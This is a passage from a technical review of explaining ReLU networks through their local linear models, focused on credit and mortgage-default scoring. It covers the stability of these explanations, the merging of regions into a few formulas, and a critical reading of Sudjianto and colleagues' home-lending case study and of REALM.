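When a case crosses a boundary, its prediction changes smoothly but its coefficients jump. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such explanations, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the explanation as piecewise constant. In the toy network, raising x₁ from 0.8 to 0.9 increased both coefficients by half. Two loan applicants with nearly the same data and score could get noticeably different reasons for their scores.

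One remedy is to train the network to have larger regions. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) reports that regions are small in normally trained networks and adds a training penalty that pushes the boundaries away from the training cases. Lee and colleagues use a similar approach to keep coefficients the same over a wider area. A bank that intends to unwrap a network could use either method during training instead of trying to repair thousands of small regions afterwards.

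### Effects that cancel

Some researchers object even to formulas in large regions. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that a local linear model mixes together parts of the network that pull in opposite directions. They prefer to explain a prediction by paths, which are sets of connected hidden units. Their example is a small network with two inputs:

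h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)

y = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 2) − 1

The sign of y determines the predicted class. At the point (1, 4), all the units are on and y is 3. The local linear model is y = −2x₁ + 5. It doesn't include x₂ because the coefficients of x₂ on the paths through h₁ (+1) and h₂ (−1) cancel.

Lim and colleagues say that the first path puts the point in the positive class and the second puts it in the negative class, so their sum combines conflicting evidence. Their method keeps the path that supports the network's prediction and reports that x₂ favours the positive class. The two paths do give x₂ opposite signs, but the arithmetic is slightly off. With the constant of 1 that they add to each path, the first path's score is −1 + 4 + 1 = 4, but the second's is −1 − 4 + 4 + 1 = 0, which is on the border between the classes.

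Unwrapping still gives the right answer for a loan applicant who wants to know whether raising x₂ would change the output. If x₂ rises from 4 to 4.5, h₁ and h₂ both rise by 0.5, and y stays at 3. Someone who relied on the path explanation and worked to raise x₂ would gain nothing. Paths help explain why the effect is zero. An input that the network ignores and an input with two cancelling effects both get a coefficient of zero, but only the second can start to affect the output when a unit switches off. For example, with x₁ still at 1 and x₂ between 1 and 3, h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so the coefficient of x₂ is +1.

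Lim and colleagues also tested paths on photographs. They added pixels to an image in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its prediction rose. Paths scored 0.936, against 0.822 for the gradient, which in a ReLU network is the same as the local coefficients. Paths also did better when pixels were removed, scoring 0.179 against 0.255 (lower is better). Explanations that hold across large changes to an image have an advantage in these tests. A local linear model describes the network's behaviour within one region, and adding or removing many pixels usually takes the image far outside it.

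### Different networks, different coefficients

Exact coefficients describe one network, and another network that predicts equally well may have different ones. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any classifier with two classes, there is another that assigns the same class to every case but whose gradients, except close to the border between the classes, can be almost anything.

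Such a classifier could be highly artificial, so their experiments with ordinary retraining matter more for banks. They trained hundreds of networks on the same data with different random starting weights, then compared which five inputs had the largest gradients for the same person in different networks.

| Dataset | Same person, different networks | Different people, same network |
|---|---|---|
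| German Credit | 27% overlap | 20% overlap |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% overlap | 55% overlap |

In the German data, two networks' explanations for the same applicant shared on average between one and two of their top five inputs, hardly more than one network's explanations for two random applicants shared. The dataset has only 800 training cases, and the networks often disagreed about the predictions too. The Taiwanese result is probably closer to what a large lender would see. There, two networks agreed on almost four of the five inputs, so about one of the five main reasons for a decision depended on the random start.

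Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain that this can happen because training does not determine the coefficients in directions where the data do not vary. If every borrower pays 40% of income in tax, a formula with coefficients of 0.1 for income and 0 for tax gives the same scores as one with 0.5 and −1. The second formula appears to reward low taxes, but no borrower can have a lower tax bill without a lower income. Ordinary logistic regression has the same problem, which statisticians call collinearity. The problem is worse in a small region, where a few similar borrowers vary in very few directions.

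Barua and colleagues repeated LIME, SHAP and their own exact method 50 times with different random seeds. The exact method ranked the inputs identically every time, while LIME's rankings on the Spambase emails had an average correlation of 0.09. The exact method involves no random sampling, so it must return the same answer on a fixed network. A bank will therefore get consistent explanations from the network it has, but the test doesn't show whether they would stay the same after retraining.

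A validator can test for that by training several networks with different random starts and checking which effects keep their sign and approximate size. Black and colleagues combine such networks, which makes the averaged gradients more consistent as the number of networks grows. The average of several ReLU networks' outputs is still piecewise linear, so a bank could unwrap it too. But the combined model can change its formula wherever any of the networks does, so it has smaller regions and more formulas to read.

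## Merging the local models and validating a home-lending network

Reading 7,423 formulas is impractical, and most of those in the FICO network rest on data from a single borrower. To reduce the number, Sudjianto and colleagues merge nearby regions that have similar local linear models, then fit one new linear model to each merged region.

### From many regions to a few groups

The algorithm first finds each region's centre, which is the average of its training cases. It links each region to the T regions with the nearest centres, and only linked regions can merge directly. T starts at about 1% of the number of regions, or 74 for FicoHeloc, and rises if necessary until the links connect all the regions.

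Next, the algorithm compares the local models by treating each one's coefficients and intercept as a list of numbers and measuring the straight-line distance between lists. In the toy network, the formula around (0.8, 0) was 0.707·x₁ + 0.707·x₂ − 0.3, and the one in the next strip was 1.061·x₁ + 1.061·x₂ − 0.6. The distance between them is √(0.354² + 0.354² + 0.3²) = 0.58. The formula at (0, 1), 2.946·x₂ − 1.2, is 2.51 away from the first, so the two strips are much better candidates for merging.

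The algorithm keeps joining the most similar linked groups until K groups remain. The analyst tries several values of K between 1 and 20. Any group with fewer than about 30 training cases then joins the nearest larger group. Finally, the algorithm fits a new linear or logistic regression to the cases in each group, usually with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many inputs.

Like joint importance, the distances depend on the units of the inputs. The clustering also gives a region with one borrower as much weight as a region with thousands, although the data provide very little information about the first region's coefficients.

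The last step matters most for interpretation because it makes a new model. The regressions are fitted to outcomes rather than to the network's predictions, so they no longer reproduce the network's output. The network's output is also continuous, while the regressions can give different predictions where two groups meet. If one formula gives log-odds of 0.2 at the border and the other gives 0.6, the predicted probability jumps from 55% to 65% when a borrower crosses it.

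The merged model still needs the original network to choose a formula. It runs each case through the network to find the activation pattern, then looks up that pattern's group. If the pattern is new, it uses the regions with the nearest centres. A validator can read the few formulas that remain, but the rule for choosing which one applies to a borrower is still hard to read from the network's weights.

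Flattening removes the need for the original network. Sudjianto and colleagues build a new network with one hidden layer and one unit per group. They give each unit the coefficients and intercept of its group's formula, fit the output weights by regression, and then train the whole network further. A unit is on wherever its formula is positive, even outside its old group, and several units can be on at once. A flattened network with three units can therefore have up to eight activation regions.

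### P-values that are too small

Most of the original regions have too few cases for the usual statistical tests, but the merged groups have enough. Sudjianto and colleagues divide each coefficient by its standard error and use the ratio to calculate a p-value, the probability of a ratio at least that extreme if the true coefficient were zero.

They demonstrate this on the two largest merged groups in CoCircles, a simulated dataset with one ring of points around another. In the first group, the coefficient of x₁ is 4.36 with a standard error of 0.80, giving a 95% confidence interval from 2.80 to 5.92. The coefficient of x₂ is 4.11 in the first group and −3.50 in the second, and both are highly significant. The signs differ, as expected, because the first group covers the lower left of the inner ring's edge and the second covers the upper left, so moving up takes a point towards the centre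 in the first group and away from it in the second.

These p-values assume that the analyst chose the groups without looking at the outcomes. Here the same outcomes were used to train the network, which determined the regions, and to test the coefficients. Even if default were unrelated to income, an overfitted network would find pockets of borrowers where default happened to rise with income and others where it happened to fall. Merging would group pockets with similar slopes, and a regression on the same borrowers could then show a "significant" effect that doesn't exist.

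A bank can avoid this by using one part of its data to train the network and form the groups, and the other to fit and test the final regressions. Sudjianto and colleagues do not split their data this way, so the merged models' confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The merged models are also no longer exact descriptions of the network, although they call the resulting interpretation "exact and consistent".

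### What merging costs in accuracy

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times on each of their four datasets. The table gives average test scores, with standard deviations across runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Original | Merged | Flattened | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave (MSE) | 0.049 (0.036) | 0.072 (0.054) | 0.084 (0.032) | 10.3 |
| CoCircles (AUC) | 0.917 (0.016) | 0.872 (0.029) | 0.885 (0.030) | 9.4 |
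| BostonHouse (MSE) | 0.0074 (0.0027) | 0.0079 (0.0021) | 0.0087 (0.0031) | 4.0 |
| FicoHeloc (AUC) | 0.800 (0.009) | 0.805 (0.009) | 0.796 (0.011) | 1.6 |

Merging clearly reduces accuracy on the two simulated datasets, where the true pattern is curved and about ten straight pieces are too few to fit it. The average error on ChirpWave rises by almost half. Accuracy falls only slightly on the house-price data. On FicoHeloc the merged model scores slightly higher, but the difference is well within one standard deviation.

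The ChirpWave network with 64 regions was unusually accurate. Its error of 0.0117 was about a quarter of the average.

The flattened networks beat networks of the same size that started from random weights, which averaged an AUC of only 0.755 on FicoHeloc. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the merged formulas are a good starting point for training. The random-start networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.110, about ten times that of the flattened networks. If 15 of the 100 runs had failed, with an AUC of 0.5, and the rest had reached 0.8, the average would be 0.755 and the standard deviation 0.107. Most of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding failed runs, which are likely in a network with only one or two hidden units. A bank could also avoid them by training several times and keeping the best result.

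In the paper's FicoHeloc example, all the regions merged into one group, so the final model was a single penalized logistic regression. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the deep network was more complicated than the data required. This is useful for a bank to know, but fitting a logistic regression at the start and comparing the scores would have shown the same thing without unwrapping the network.

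### The home-lending network

The main case study is about predicting mortgage defaults. Sudjianto and colleagues started with a million records, about 1% of them defaults, and altered the data for confidentiality. They then discarded most of the non-defaults to get equal numbers of each outcome. The 55 inputs include the borrower's credit score, the forecast loan-to-value ratio, whether the loan is currently delinquent, the unemployment rate, and how many periods ahead the model is predicting.

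The network has two hidden layers of five units each. Its ten units allow 1,024 activation patterns, and the training data produced 62 of them, each defining a region with its own linear model. Just 14 of these regions (23%) contained a single training case or a single class, compared with 98% for FicoHeloc. The largest region held 2,303 of the 6,568 training cases, and the 16 largest held 91%. The network was therefore fairly readable before any merging, mainly because its designers kept it small.

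A validator could use the unwrapped formulas to check the direction of the main effects. A higher credit score lowered the predicted probability of default and a higher loan-to-value ratio raised it, as a lender would expect. Sudjianto and colleagues left the 14 smallest or single-class regions out of their plot of the coefficients, so the plot would not have shown a wrong sign in one of those regions.

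Merging reduced the 62 regions to three groups:

| Group | Training cases | Share that defaulted | AUC on own cases | AUC on all training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| High credit quality | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 |

In the middle group, which has 85% of the cases, credit score and loan-to-value ratio matter most. In the low-quality group, the most important input is whether the borrower is already behind on payments, and loans that are up to date are less likely to default. In the high-quality group, the most important input is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis began in 2007. Sudjianto and colleagues attribute this to stricter lending standards after the crisis.

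The effect of the prediction horizon also changes sign, since a longer horizon lowers the predicted risk for low-quality loans and raises it for high-quality ones. Sudjianto and colleagues consider this consistent with credit theory, because a weak borrower who has kept paying for a long time has passed the riskiest period.

The original network had a test AUC of 0.8316, compared with 0.8388 for the merged model and 0.8368 for a flattened network with three hidden units. On these figures, a bank could replace 62 formulas with three and rank borrowers slightly better.

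### Would one logistic regression have done as well?

An inconsistency in the reported results makes the case study less convincing. Sudjianto and colleagues give the original network's test AUC as 0.8316 in their tables but as 84.29% in the text. The two figures differ by 0.011, which is more than the 0.007 gain from merging, so if the figure in the text is correct, merging lowered the test AUC.

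It is also unclear exactly what data they used. A year later, in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) reported the same results, including both AUC figures, but described a sample of 16,000 mortgage loans from 2004 to 2014, half of them defaults. The original description fits the results better, because a third of a million records with a 1% default rate would contain about 3,300 defaults, and the three merged groups contain about 3,280.

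The difference matters because the later paper says that each loan appears several times. Sudjianto and Zhang kept all of a loan's records in the same part of the data, so that no loan was in both the training and test sets. The 2020 paper doesn't mention this precaution. Without it, the test scores would be too high. Repeated records also make ordinary standard errors too small, because ten records of one loan contain less information than records of ten different loans.

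The two smaller groups have very little data on the rarer outcome. About 32 of the 219 high-quality cases defaulted, and the low-quality group has only about 72 borrowers who did not default. The formula for the high-quality group can use 55 inputs, and its AUC of 0.987 was measured on the same cases used to fit it, so the score probably reflects overfitting, even with the penalty that Sudjianto and colleagues applied. The finding about loans from before the crisis is based on those 32 defaults.

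Used alone on all the training cases, the middle group's formula has an AUC of 0.854, slightly higher than the 0.8532 of the three formulas together, so the other two add nothing to the ranking of those cases. Sudjianto and colleagues say the formulas do better on their own groups than on all the data, but this is false for the largest group, which has 85% of the cases.

The original regions already supported the same conclusion, since each of the 16 largest had a formula that ranked the whole training set better than it ranked the region's own cases. PiML's guide concludes from a similar result in a different credit example that "a simpler model like GLM may be good enough". GLM stands for generalized linear model, which here means logistic regression.

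Sudjianto and colleagues do not report how a plain logistic regression performs on the home-lending data. This is a serious omission because the bank would otherwise use that model. The training scores suggest that it would perform nearly as well as the merged model. If so, the case study shows that a validator can inspect a small ReLU network, but it gives the bank no reason to use one.

A bank would also have to correct the predicted probabilities before using them. The model learned from data in which half the cases defaulted, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to roughly 1% in the original population. This correction is routine and does not affect AUC.

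### Training for fewer regions

In their 2021 paper, Sudjianto and Zhang try to get fewer regions from the start by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective. The penalty is a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes many weights to exactly zero. A local model is trivial if an entire hidden layer is off, which makes the output constant. With a suitable penalty, the CoCircles network had only about ten non-trivial local models, compared with 530 local models in the 2020 network, including any trivial ones.

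Unlike merging, penalizing the weights keeps the local formulas an exact match for the network, because they still come directly from it. But the penalty's effect is not guaranteed, as Barua and colleagues found when they tested weight penalties on other data.

Sudjianto and Zhang also rate the interpretability of several kinds of model from one to four stars. They give local ratings for explaining a single case and its surroundings, and global ratings for explaining the model's behaviour over the whole dataset.

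| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 4 | 4 |
| Generalized additive model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 4 | 2.5 |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, not measurements, but they are informative because the authors had every reason to be generous. Even with the penalty, the network gets one star for global linearity, which on their scale means it cannot satisfy that condition. Checking a model's conceptual soundness is largely a global task. A validator wants to know that a lower credit score raises the risk for everyone, and a correct explanation for one borrower doesn't establish that.

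The researchers described these networks more cautiously over time. In April 2021, the talk abstract on NVIDIA's site called them "interpretable and self-explanatory". In their 2024 paper on model validation, Sudjianto and Zhang listed them as locally interpretable, together with boosted trees that have a linear model in each leaf. For global interpretability, they recommended the functional ANOVA model, which adds up a curve for each input and a surface for each of a few pairs of inputs, all of which can be plotted. The home-lending case also lacks the comparison with simpler models that they call for in the 2024 paper.

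Local explanations are still useful in lending because US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an applicant, and the coefficients of the applicant's region can help supply them. *Regularized ReLU Neural Network for Self-explanatory Credit Scoring Model*, an abstract on the website of a University of Edinburgh research centre, proposes using L1-penalized networks for this purpose. It also notes that lenders traditionally divide applicants into segments and build a separate scorecard for each. A merged network has the same structure, except that it learns the segments from the data.

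### A newer way to form the groups

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) also replace a ReLU network with a small set of linear models, but they group cases by activation pattern instead of comparing coefficients. Since a deep network can have nearly as many patterns as cases, they first train a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate it. They then cluster the cases by the student's on-off patterns and fit a penalized linear model to each cluster. Each prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, usually with almost all the weight on one model.

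They tested the method on three tabular datasets and averaged the results over five runs. The Covertype task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land. The other two tasks are to predict the number of bicycles rented in an hour (Bike Sharing) and the median house value in a district (California Housing), both scored by root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Dataset | Linear or logistic regression | REALM | Student | Original network | Groups |
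|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 30 |
| Bike Sharing (RMSE) | 203 | 142 | 90 | 89 | 50 |
| California Housing (RMSE) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 150 |

REALM closes between 45% and 70% of the gap between the regression and the original network. The student performs almost as well as the original, so nearly all the loss comes from replacing the student with a limited number of linear models. More groups do not always help. On Bike Sharing, the average error was 135 with 10 groups and 142 with 50.

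Unlike the home-lending study, Cheng and colleagues' tests include a plain regression, and they show a clear benefit from using several linear models. But the tests did not include Sudjianto and colleagues' merging algorithm, so it isn't known which way of forming groups works better.

The rule that assigns cases to groups in REALM is hidden, so Cheng and colleagues train a second logistic regression, the "explanatory gate", to predict a case's group from its inputs. It reproduces the groups almost perfectly on Covertype and Bike Sharing, with AUCs of 1.000 and 0.988, but reaches only 0.738 for the 150 groups in California Housing. In another version, the gate itself assigns the cases, with about the same accuracy. This version consists entirely of readable linear formulas and doesn't need a neural network to make predictions.

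There is still a lot to read because the linear models keep nearly all the inputs. The Bike Sharing model has up to 950 coefficients, 19 for each of the 50 groups, not counting those in the gate. Some coefficients also change sign between groups, and a validator would have to decide whether each change makes sense.
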